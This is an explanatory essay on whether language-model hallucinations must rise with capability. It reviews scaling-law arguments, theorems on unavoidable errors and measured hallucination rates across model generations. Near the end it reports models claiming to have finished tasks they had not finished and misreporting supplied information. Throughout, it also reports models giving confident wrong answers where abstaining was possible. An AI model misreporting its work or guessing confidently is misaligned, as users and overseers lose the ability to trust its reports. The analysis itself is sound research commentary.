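The second explanation relies on a theorem by Calude and Longo about spurious correlations, which are patterns that a random process could have produced. Very few long strings of binary digits have enough real structure to compress. Among strings of 1,024 digits, fewer than one in 10³⁸ can be compressed to a realistic degree. Coveney and Succi infer that spurious patterns overwhelm true ones as datasets grow. However, the theorem counts every possible string equally, and text is not random, because people write it about a world that has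 regularities. Kaplan and colleagues also measured loss on text that the models had not trained on, where spurious patterns should not help. That loss fell as the training data grew, but it should have risen if spurious patterns had overwhelmed the true ones.

### The reply about the floor

Critics objected that exponents fitted without an irreducible floor on the loss are biased. In *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) reply that including the floor does not help. As the reducible part shrinks, the floor makes up more of the total loss, so each increase in model size removes a smaller percentage of that total. They calculate that if the exponent is 1/3 and the floor is a fraction p of the loss at model size N = 1, the floor dominates once N is well above ((1 − p)/p)³. For a floor of 10%, that value is only 729.

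The arithmetic is right, but percentage changes in the total loss are a poor measure of progress. A perfect predictor's loss would consist entirely of the floor, so more parameters would not lower it. By this measure, scaling would look like a complete failure even though the predictor was already perfect. Succi and colleagues also argue that a floor is a defect, because a sound numerical method should approach the exact answer as resources grow. That is reasonable for an equation with one solution, but an unfinished sentence usually has many acceptable next words, so even a perfect predictor would have some loss.

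Succi and colleagues' other argument is geometric. Suppose describing the data takes d independent coordinates. Dividing a d-dimensional unit cube into N equal small cubes gives each a side of N^(−1/d). If a network approximates a smooth function with a flat piece in each small cube, its error is proportional to the side squared. Its squared error is then proportional to N^(−4/d), which gives an exponent of 4/d. They put d at around 100 for chatbots, making the exponent 0.04, and expect rougher data to make it smaller still.

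In this derivation the loss goes to zero as N grows, so the result should apply to the part of the loss above the floor. For that part, the fits in the table give exponents of 0.13 to 0.34, three to eight times larger. Barkeshli and colleagues also found scaling laws in networks trained on random walks between linked points, where the data have no obvious geometry of this kind.

### From prediction loss to task error

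Even an accurate formula for loss would not predict how often a model gets answers wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their formula by training a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and about four times the text. Chinchilla's loss on a set of Wikipedia articles was about 4% lower than Gopher's (1.97 against 2.05). Its error rate on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, was 19% lower (32.4% against 40.0%), and its average error rate on 62 tasks from a collection called BIG-bench was 23% lower. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that Chinchilla's larger training set may have included some of the Wikipedia articles used in the test, so the true difference in loss may be smaller.

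Loss and error can differ this much because loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have little effect on whether an answer is right. Suppose one token in a hundred determines whether the answer is right, and a better model raises the probability of the right token from 0.4 to 0.6 while the only alternative falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The average loss falls by only 0.004, but if the model always writes the most likely token, its answer changes from wrong to right. Loss can also fall without error falling, if a model gets better only at predicting style or punctuation. Coveney and Succi's factor of 10¹⁰ is therefore what a tenfold lower loss requires, and the factor for a tenfold lower error rate on a given task could be very different.

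Developers can also lower error without a larger model. Reinforcement learning rewards right answers directly, so its benefits may not show up in a formula for a model's error in predicting text. Reinforcement learning may be why o1 outscored GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest chat model at the time. Developers can also train a small model for longer. Hoffmann and colleagues' rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter, but Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 1,900 per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

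Using more computation when a model answers also helps. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses experiments in which models made many independent attempts at mathematics and programming problems, and success rose with the number of attempts along a power law. On a single problem, success can rise much faster. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.5%. A person or program still has to pick out the correct attempt, so this works best where answers can be checked reliably.

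### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Larger models have done worse on some tasks, a pattern known as inverse scaling. In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with misconceptions, such as "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" The largest models they tested were generally the least truthful, probably because they were better at imitating what people write.

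The pattern did not hold for long. Without examples in the prompt, Chinchilla answered 43.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 29.5% for Gopher. This shows that a model can become both better at predicting text and more truthful, though not that size helps, since Chinchilla is the smaller model.

A contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize then collected eleven tasks on which larger models did worse. In 2022, Wei and colleagues at Google retested them on models with up to 540 billion parameters and five times the training computation of those tested in the contest. Performance still declined with size on only four of the tasks. On six, it fell and then recovered as models grew, and on the remaining one it improved. In one of the contest's tasks, models judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, in cases where a sensible bet lost or a foolish one won. Several generations of OpenAI's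 models had got worse at this, but GPT-4 answered nearly every question correctly.

Inverse scaling is real, but it affected particular tasks over particular ranges of model size, and most known cases reversed. Chinchilla also did worse than Gopher on four MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, so an average improvement can hide losses in individual subjects. Hallucination rates in newer models can't be attributed to size alone, since those models differ in many other ways.

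### The kind of ceiling this could support

Scaling laws provide little evidence for a hard limit on capability. The floor E is a hard limit on predicting text, but a model that reached it would predict text as well as anything could. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) goes further, claiming that every task has a maximum reliability that no model can exceed at any scale. This is plausible when the question doesn't determine the answer, as with the result of a coin toss. It is less plausible for a sum or a proof, where the question does determine the answer, and nothing in the fits suggests a limit there.

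Even a loss curve that stopped falling would not prove that there is a true floor, because, as *Coupled Scaling* (2026) points out, a temporary shortage of data or a problem with training can look the same over a short range. If longer training restored the old slope, the cause was temporary. Better evidence of a floor would be several well-chosen approaches levelling off at the same loss over a long range of resources.

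The evidence does support a cost limit on how far pre-training alone can reduce loss. Liu and Gore's exponent implies that cutting the reducible loss tenfold takes a million times the computation. That is far less than Coveney and Succi's factor of 10²⁰, but still more than anyone could simply buy.

Liu and Gore expect the exponents to stay fixed, but the coefficients depend on the design of the network and the choice of data. At an exponent of 1/6, a method that halved the coefficient would halve the reducible loss, which would otherwise take 64 times the computation.

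## Proofs that some errors cannot be removed

Several theorems establish that language models must make some errors, however large or well trained they are. These theorems rule out a perfect model, but that does not limit how capable a model can become, although researchers and journalists often cite them as evidence of a fundamental limit on AI. To support premise 2, a theorem would have to show that errors become more common as systems become more capable.

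### Diagonal arguments

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, define a simplified world in which every question has exactly one right answer, which a computer program could work out. They say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong.

Their proof starts with any set of models that a program could list one after another. All current language models belong to such a set, because each finishes its calculation in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The proof counts each stage of a model's training as a separate model and also lists every possible question. It then defines the right answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. With three models and yes-or-no questions, the construction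 might look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **Yes** | No | No |
| Model 2 | Yes | **Yes** | No |
| Model 3 | No | Yes | **No** |
| Right answer | No | No | Yes |

The right answers differ from every entry on the diagonal of the table, so every model on the list is wrong at least once. Georg Cantor used the same method in the nineteenth century to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others.

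With a small change, the argument shows that every model on the list makes infinitely many errors. If the right answer to question n differs from the answers of the first n models, model 1 is wrong on every question and model 500 is wrong from question 500 onwards. The argument also works for a list of one model, so for any computable system there is some world in which it makes infinitely many errors. This includes teams of models and models that check their own work, which are also computable systems.

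The argument has a serious weakness as evidence for a ceiling because it makes the right answers depend on the models' answers. In the real world, the sum of 7 and 5 is the same whatever a calculator outputs. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a model must make errors in arithmetic, medicine or any other particular subject. The right answers in the proof's constructed world are also computable, so some program that isn't on the list gets every question right.

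Xu and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their result. A model that never answers doesn't hallucinate, and the theorem for single models doesn't apply to a model that draws on a database or search engine. A larger model can also reduce errors, and possibly eliminate them, on tasks within its computing power. They add that their theory doesn't account for errors on such tasks, and a wrong birthday is one such error.

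Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, repeat the diagonal argument, but their proof of infinitely many errors has a mistake. For question k, they set the correct answer to differ from the answer of the model whose number is the remainder from dividing k by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so the proof guarantees only one error per model. Xu and colleagues' proof avoids this mistake, so the result still holds.

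Mohsin and colleagues also use the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. If a model got only finitely many cases wrong, someone could put the right answers to those cases in a table and use the model for all the others. The combination would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the model must get infinitely many cases wrong.

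This example is more convincing than one that relies on a world designed to contradict the models, because programmers want to know whether their programs will stop. But the proof applies only if the model must answer yes or no every time. A model that abstained unless it had proved its answer would never be wrong.

### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Suppose a model is wrong on every question longer than 10,000 words and right on all the others. It is wrong on infinitely many possible questions, but if only one in a million of the questions it is asked is that long, its error rate is one in a million.

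Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, turn this observation into a theorem. With a suitable algorithm, enough good training data and some prior knowledge of typical question lengths, developers can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as they like. This holds even in worlds where every model makes infinitely many errors. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that hallucinations that cause trouble in practice come from the data or the algorithm, not from the limit that the diagonal argument establishes.

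This is a good reply to the diagonal argument, but "enough" data could be an impossible amount. The theorem assumes nothing about how the answers to different questions are related, so a model may be unable to work out an answer it has never seen. The statistical theorems deal with this problem.

### Facts that appear only once

Some facts follow no pattern. For example, nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a model trained to predict text will get a certain share of such facts wrong, even if its training data contain no errors.

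Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of these are about someone whose birthday appears only once. If we set aside one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that no other statement gives that person's birthday. The next statement from the same source therefore has about a 20% chance of being about someone whose birthday is not in the data. Turing devised this way of estimating how much is missing from a sample.

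The proof also depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which the forecast was a 30% chance of rain. Pre-training tends to make language models calibrated, because correcting a systematic mismatch between a model's probabilities and the real frequencies would lower its loss. If 20% of birthday statements in the real source are about unfamiliar people, a calibrated model will also write about unfamiliar people roughly 20% of the time. It can only guess their birthdays, and 364 out of 365 guesses will be wrong, so about 20% of its birthday statements will be wrong.

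Kalai and Vempala considered models that write without a prompt. Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. In the birthday example, a calibrated model's error rate must be at least 18%. The bound is nearly tight, since the paper also describes a calibrated model whose error rate would be at most about 20.1%.

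Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data, the share of items that appear only once stays about the same as the dataset grows. The bound would then stay about the same too, so more data may not help.

The result covers only some errors. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to make errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or to invent references to articles, which usually appear in many places. *Innovation* (2026) points out that their framework has no independent notion of truth. Under that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one.

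The bound also does not apply if the model is not calibrated. Kalai and Vempala write that their result "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable", because post-training can reduce hallucination while making the model less calibrated. A model could say "I don't know" about every unfamiliar birthday and make no errors. It would no longer be calibrated, because people rarely write "I don't know" in the kind of text it learned from, but few users would mind.

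### Why generating is at least as hard as judging

Kalai and colleagues derive the birthday result from a more general theorem that compares writing statements with judging whether they are valid. In the judging test, half the statements are valid statements from the training text and half are random errors. We can use a language model as the judge by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors.

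This judge accepts an error only if the model writes it with probability above 1/E. Each such error makes up 1/(2E) of the test, so the model writes these errors at least twice as often as the judge wrongly accepts them.

The judge can also reject valid statements. If these make up 10% of the training text, they make up 5% of the test. A calibrated model must also spend 10% of its probability on statements below the threshold. If there are V valid statements, they can account for at most V/E of this, because each has a probability of 1/E or less. The rest must go to errors. Adding the two cases together gives

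error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − V/E − δ

The judge can do no better than chance on unfamiliar birthdays and is wrong about half the time, so nearly all the model's statements about those birthdays will be wrong.

The theorem also explains errors that come from a poor model. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from only the two words before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model has only "out of" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If half the prompts begin with "She" and half with "He", it must be wrong at least half the time. A model that uses the whole sentence has no such limit. Similarly, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 correctly counts the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" by spelling the word out, though an earlier DeepSeek model got it wrong. In both cases, the more capable model makes fewer errors, and the theorem's lower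 bound on errors is also lower.

### Why tests reward guessing

Abstaining can prevent these errors, but models still guess after post-training. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten influential tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining. On such a test, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so even a random guess at a birthday, with one chance in 365, scores higher on average than "I don't know".

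"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns one point and the model is right with probability p, its average score for answering is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is greater than t.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Threshold 50% (lose 1 point) | Threshold 90% (lose 9 points) |
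|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −6.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Abstaining always scores zero, so a model that is 80% sure should answer at the 50% threshold but not at the 90% one.

The mathematics shows which strategy scores best, but not how much of the hallucination in real models comes from training them to do well on such tests. Other incentives probably contribute. Mohsin and colleagues note that human raters, whose preferences developers use in post-training, often prefer a confident answer to a hesitant one. Still, test-makers can change the incentive their tests create by rewriting the scoring rules, so it does not limit how intelligent AI can become.

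A model that abstains still can't give the birthday. The theorem therefore limits what a model can answer from its training data alone. A person who has never read someone's birthday has the same limitation, but can look it up.

### Too few operations for one answer

A calculation that needs a billion operations can't finish in a million. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, use this principle to argue for a bound on a language model's "intelligence". They estimate that a model performs about N²·d operations on a prompt of N tokens, where d is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. The N² comes from comparing every token with every other. This number depends on the prompt's length, not on how hard the question is. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, always performed 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token prompt.

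Sikka and Sikka's theorem concerns a prompt of length N that contains a task of size n, where n is less than N. They claim that if the task takes on the order of n³ operations or more, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate". One of their examples is multiplying two n × n matrices, or grids of numbers, which takes about n³ operations by the usual method. Their proof cites a 1965 theorem by Hartmanis and Stearns, which shows that some problems can be solved in a larger amount of time but not in a smaller one.

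They apply the same reasoning to checking answers. To confirm by brute force that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, a model would have to compare it with about 6 × 10¹⁶ others. They conclude that one AI agent can't, in general, verify another's work on such tasks.

The theorem is too strong as stated. If n is less than d, then n³ is always less than N²·d. With d = 3,000, n = 1,000 and N = 2,000, the task takes 1 billion operations and the formula allows 12 billion. The matrix example has a similar problem. Two 100 × 100 matrices take up at least 20,000 tokens, so N² alone is at least 400 million, while multiplying the matrices takes only about 1 million operations. Hartmanis and Stearns's theorem describes how work grows as inputs become arbitrarily long, so it can't establish that a model will fail at any particular input size. Sikka and Sikka also count a right answer as a hallucination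 if the model did not carry out the task correctly, which is not how most people use the word.

More importantly, a model repeats this work for each token it writes. Software can reuse some earlier results, but each token still adds computation, so a reasoning model that writes 10,000 intermediate tokens can use far more computation than one that answers immediately.

Sikka and Sikka doubt that this solves the problem, though they leave a rigorous analysis to later work. Their first reason is that each step is still limited in the same way. An ordinary computer chip also does little work per step, yet it completes very large calculations by taking many steps and storing the results. Their second reason is that some tasks need far more steps than a model's token budget allows. This is correct, but it is also true of every computer, and the budget can grow.

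Sikka and Sikka limit their claim to individual models. They write that "multiple LLMs working together can obviously achieve higher abilities", and they mention using composite systems and adding more rigorous methods as ways to reduce the problem. A model with access to a computer can write and run a short program to multiply the matrices.

### A maximum reliability for each task

None of the theorems so far gives a maximum score for a task. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, tries to derive one, noting that diagonal arguments prove that failures must happen without indicating how many to expect. The proposed ceiling is

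R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y)

X is the prompt and Y is the target output. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone sees the prompt, and I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. If eight outputs are equally likely, the uncertainty is 3 bits. If the prompt narrows them down to two, 1 bit remains, so the prompt has removed 2 of the 3 bits and R* is 2/3. The proof is that a model has only the prompt to work from, and processing the prompt can't add information about the target.

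In this example, the best possible model would choose the target half the time, not two-thirds, so R* is not a success rate.

R* is 1 for proofs, arithmetic and fully specified programs, so the ceiling is perfect performance. R* may be lower for factual questions and medical diagnosis because the prompt leaves out information that a search or another medical test could supply. Majumdar finds a permanent gap only for tasks such as creative writing, where the right output depends on taste.

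Test scores partly fit this pattern. On mathematics tests where the best models' scores have levelled off, those scores are nearly perfect, while on most writing tests they are well below the maximum. But a poem that differs from the target poem is not necessarily a mistake, and no human poet could guess the target either. For such tasks, R* measures how predictable the output is, much like the irreducible loss in scaling laws.

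Majumdar also argues that the ceiling falls as the output gets longer, and falls faster for poetry, where each line depends on many others, than for code, where most errors stay local. The proofs of these claims contain mistakes. One proof assumes that the error rate per token is *at most* ε and concludes that the chance of an error somewhere in L tokens is *at least* 1 − e^(−εL). A model that never makes errors satisfies the assumption but not the conclusion. Another step uses Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much two probability distributions can differ, as if it guaranteed that they differ by at least a certain amount.

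### Whether any bound rises with capability

Mohsin and colleagues claim that "LLM failures scale with capability", but none of their four theorems on hallucination shows this. Some of their results suggest the opposite. For example, they prove that a model of limited size can't store unlimited patternless facts, because there are more possible sets of answers than there are models of that size. A larger model can store more facts, so this limit becomes less restrictive as models grow.

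They also calculate how many training examples a model needs to learn m patternless yes-or-no facts with an error rate of at most ε and a probability of at least 1 − δ (here δ is the chance of failure, not miscalibration). They get on the order of (m/ε²) log(m/δ). This is much too high if the examples are correct and cover the facts evenly, because m ln(m/δ) random examples are then enough to include every fact with the required probability, and a model that memorised them would make no errors. For an error rate of 1%, the two figures differ by a factor of about 10,000. The formula concerns how much data a model needs and does not show that more capable models make more errors.

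The formula in their paper that most resembles premise 2 is a standard result from learning theory. It sets an upper limit on a model's error on new questions. The limit equals the model's error on the training examples plus a term that generally grows with the model's complexity, meaning its capacity to fit different patterns. But the actual error doesn't have to rise with the limit, and double descent shows that error can fall as networks grow.

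Kalai and colleagues describe the trade-off that comes closest to linking error with capability. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and other theorists have proved that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A model that attempts a wider range of statements may therefore have to make some errors. But the theorem does not imply that its error rate must rise as it gets better at learning.

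*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies how often algorithms make errors when they see examples from an unknown language and must produce new ones. Some collections of languages require a higher error rate than others. In the worst case, an adversary who chooses the examples can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a correct string. These limits depend on which languages are possible, so they come from the difficulty of the task.

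These theorems can show that a perfect language model is impossible under certain conditions, but none shows that the error rate must grow as a system becomes more capable. They therefore can't show that errors will eventually cancel the gains from greater capability.

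## Measured hallucination rates in larger and newer models

The theorems do not show whether real models make up more falsehoods as they become more capable, so researchers have to measure it. Two results, from 2024 and 2025, convinced many people that more capable models do make up more. In both, newer models answered questions that older models had avoided, and got many of them wrong.

### Wrong answers where there used to be none

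*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared models within three families (GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM) and sorted their responses into right, wrong and avoidant. The later models in a family were usually larger, and developers had trained them more heavily to follow instructions.

The larger models did better on hard questions, but later models often gave a plausible wrong answer where early ones had avoided the question. According to Particle.news' *Research Reveals Larger AI Models Are More Prone to Inaccuracies*, people checking the answers often struggled to spot the wrong ones. The later models still failed on some easy questions, so users could not safely stop checking at any level of difficulty. The AlphaGalileo press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* quotes Schellaert's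 conclusion that the models are becoming "increasingly unreliable from a human point of view".

Wrong answers can therefore become more common from one generation of models to the next. But right answers also became more common, and the avoidance that disappeared was often unintelligible output from early models rather than an admission of ignorance. The increase in wrong answers was also largest between raw models and those trained to follow instructions, so the results are weaker evidence about size than the paper's title suggests.

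Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of the same problems in newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They call these examples anecdotal. The examples were picked because they show these problems, so they don't measure how common the problems are.

### OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini

In April 2025, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model, and OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* included a test called PersonQA, which asks about people using publicly available facts. Both new models gave more wrong answers than o1, an earlier reasoning model. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced the results on his blog:

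| | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

The last column is 100% minus the other two. OpenAI describes PersonQA as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, but then the right and wrong answers should add up to 100%. It is more likely that the figures are shares of all questions and the remainder is questions the model declined to answer.

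In a passage Willison quotes, OpenAI said it had expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models have less knowledge of the world. It attributed o3's result to the model making more claims overall, which led to more of both accurate and inaccurate ones. OpenAI added that it needed more research to understand why.

The figures fit this explanation. Out of every 100 questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. Someone who could easily check the answers would be better off with o3, while someone who had to take them on trust would probably be worse off. Willison doubted that the result deserved its dozens of headlines. He also noted that OpenAI had apparently published no further details of PersonQA, so outsiders couldn't judge how typical its questions were.

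### Four ways to count

There are three common ways to measure hallucination when a model answers questions from memory. The overall error rate is the share of all questions that the model answers incorrectly. The attempted error rate is the share of the questions it attempts that it answers incorrectly. The missed-abstention rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and abstentions.

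These measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose an old model and a new one each face the same 100 questions:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 80 |
| Wrong | 20 | 15 |
| Abstained | 30 | 5 |
| Overall error rate | 20/100 = **20%** | 15/100 = **15%** |
| Attempted error rate | 20/70 = 29% | 15/95 = 16% |
| Missed-abstention rate | 20/50 = **40%** | 15/20 = **75%** |

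The new model gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but its missed-abstention rate has nearly doubled. This is mainly because it now correctly answers most of the questions the old model did not, which shrinks the rate's denominator from 50 questions to 20. In an extreme case, a model that got 99 questions right and one wrong would have a missed-abstention rate of 100%.

The missed-abstention rate is useful to someone who asks about obscure subjects, because it indicates how often a model fails to abstain when it lacks the answer. But it is a poor measure of how many falsehoods a typical user will see.

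On PersonQA, o3 did worse than o1 by all three measures, though the size of the gap varied. If all responses that were neither correct nor incorrect were abstentions, the overall error rate rose from 16% to 33%, the attempted error rate from 25% to 36%, and the missed-abstention rate from 30% to 80%.

A fourth measure, the unfaithful-summary rate, is the share of a model's summaries that contain claims the source text does not support. It tests faithfulness to the text rather than memory, so a true fact that the model adds from memory counts as a hallucination, but a false claim copied accurately from the text does not.

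### A year of results on the same test

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs one of the most detailed tests of factual memory. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. Models can't search the web and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model grades the responses.

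The company's published "hallucination rate" is the missed-abstention rate. It also publishes a net score, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. In November 2025, only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero, which is the score a model would get by declining to answer every question.

Scores have risen a great deal since then. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis moved to a harder version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. The table covers Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models on both versions.

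| Model | Right | Overall error rate | Missed-abstention rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 64% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (harder version) | 79% | 12% | about 57% | 67 |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | at most 65% | at most 22% | at most 63% | 44 |

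The overall error rates and some of the other figures are calculated from the published scores. The GPT-5.5 row uses an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. A later Artificial Analysis leaderboard gives GPT-6 Astra's net score but does not place the model among the three most accurate. The third most accurate model scored 65%, so Astra's accuracy was at most 65%. Together with the net score, this sets an upper limit on its error rates.

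The overall error rate fell by more than half in both the Claude and GPT families, although it rose slightly between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The missed-abstention rate rose in both families and then fell, leaving it higher than in 2025 for Claude and lower for GPT. If premise 2 means that more capable models give more wrong answers to the same questions, these results contradict it over the year as a whole.

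The step from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 resembles the one from o1 to o3. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributes Fable 5.1's higher missed-abstention rate to the model attempting more questions. In Artificial Analysis's figures, the shares of right and wrong answers each rose by about 1.8 percentage points, so the change helped only if a right answer does more good than a wrong one does harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports the same pattern for Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards. It abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers.

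Some of the improvement since 2025 may come from how Jackson and colleagues chose the questions. They tested candidate questions on models from several leading companies to make sure the final set was difficult. The set will therefore include some questions that the models of the time missed by bad luck, which lowers their scores relative to those of later models. This effect is unlikely to explain a rise in accuracy from 36% to 79%, though, especially since the 79% figure comes from the harder version.

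Newer models might also have memorised answers to the tenth of the questions that the company has published. But when Artificial Analysis compared 86 models in October 2026, their net scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the published questions than on the private ones.

Comparisons between testers are less reliable. Anthropic ran the public questions itself and reported a net score of 57 for Mythos 5.1, while Artificial Analysis reported 43 for Fable 5.1. The score for a single model can also change. The Decoder reported a missed-abstention rate of 55% for Fable 5 at its launch in June 2026, but by September Artificial Analysis reported 63.6%. A difference of a few points between separate reports therefore means little.

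Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest missed-abstention rates on the harder version, at 4%. The third-best net score was 64, so Carbon can have answered at most about 66% of the questions correctly, compared with 79% for Fable 5.2. But it gave wrong answers to less than 4% of all the questions, at most about a third of Fable 5.2's overall error rate. Carbon may be the better choice for someone who would much rather have no answer than a wrong one. Its low rate also shows that a leading model does not have to guess when it doesn't know the answer.

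### Ordinary conversations and supplied texts

Rates like these would alarm anyone who took them as a guide to daily use, but the questions are deliberately obscure. OpenAI has also tested models on thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. AIGazine reports these results for the versions of GPT-5 that reason before answering:

| | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
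|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Here too the rate rose in one generation and fell in the next. The rates in the second column are higher because a response usually contains many claims.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors and was much less likely to repeat the one the user had reported. If some of the reported errors were Sol's own, the comparison favours Astra, because those conversations were chosen for Sol's failures. OpenAI also gave both models tasks that would normally need a web search while the search tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as Astra did.

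Models can also misreport information they have been given, such as the contents of a file or what the user asked for. Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated investigations of each of its models and found that Mythos 5.1 made this kind of mistake significantly less often than earlier Claude models. It also claimed less often to have finished tasks it hadn't finished. But Mythos 5.1 gave more wrong answers than Mythos 5 when answering from memory, so an upgrade can reduce one kind of hallucination and increase another.

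Models rank differently again on summarization. On a test by the company Vectara, GPT-5.4 Mini wrote unfaithful summaries 5.5% of the time, GPT-5.5 9.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 12.0%, according to CodingFleet, a software company's blog. On AA-Omniscience, however, Opus 4.7 had a net score of 26, ahead of GPT-5.5's 20. The difference in ranking may be partly because a model that knows more has more true facts it could add to a summary, but the published rates do not separate true additions from false ones.

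### The effect of size

Jackson and colleagues found that, among models with published parameter counts, larger ones answered more questions correctly. But larger models did not consistently have lower missed-abstention rates, and several small ones had better net scores than models of similar or greater size.

Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, shows how easily a low error rate can mislead. It answered only 16% of the questions correctly, less than half as many as Claude 4.1 Opus, but its missed-abstention rate was 26%, against about 49% for Opus. Its overall error rate was also lower, at about 22% against 31%, mainly because it answered fewer questions. Excluding partly correct answers, about 58% of Haiku's answers were wrong, compared with 46% for Opus.

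Much smaller models can also have low missed-abstention rates. LFM3-1.7B, with a rate of 8%, came third behind the two Gemini models on the harder version of the test. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on an earlier leaderboard, at 1%. A model with one or two billion parameters can't store many obscure facts, so a low rate on this test means that it usually declines to answer.

o4-mini shows that small size does not guarantee caution. It knew less than o3 and attempted nearly as many PersonQA questions, so it gave more wrong answers. Larger models can store more facts, but how often a model of any size hallucinates depends on what it does when it lacks the fact.

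### The effect of abstention

*KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a database of linked facts, comes close to isolating the effect of abstention on hallucination rates. Two models of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, showed the same breadth of knowledge on this test, each describing the subject correctly in 38.8% of cases. Llama abstained in about 31% of cases and gave a false description in 30.0%. Gemma abstained in only about 3% and gave a false description in 58.7%, almost twice Llama's rate.

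Abstention also has a drawback, because it leaves users without answers. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-Mini each declined about half the questions in the same test, and GPT-oss-20B declined 56%. *KGHaluBench* suggests that a model should at least tell users where to find reliable information when it declines.

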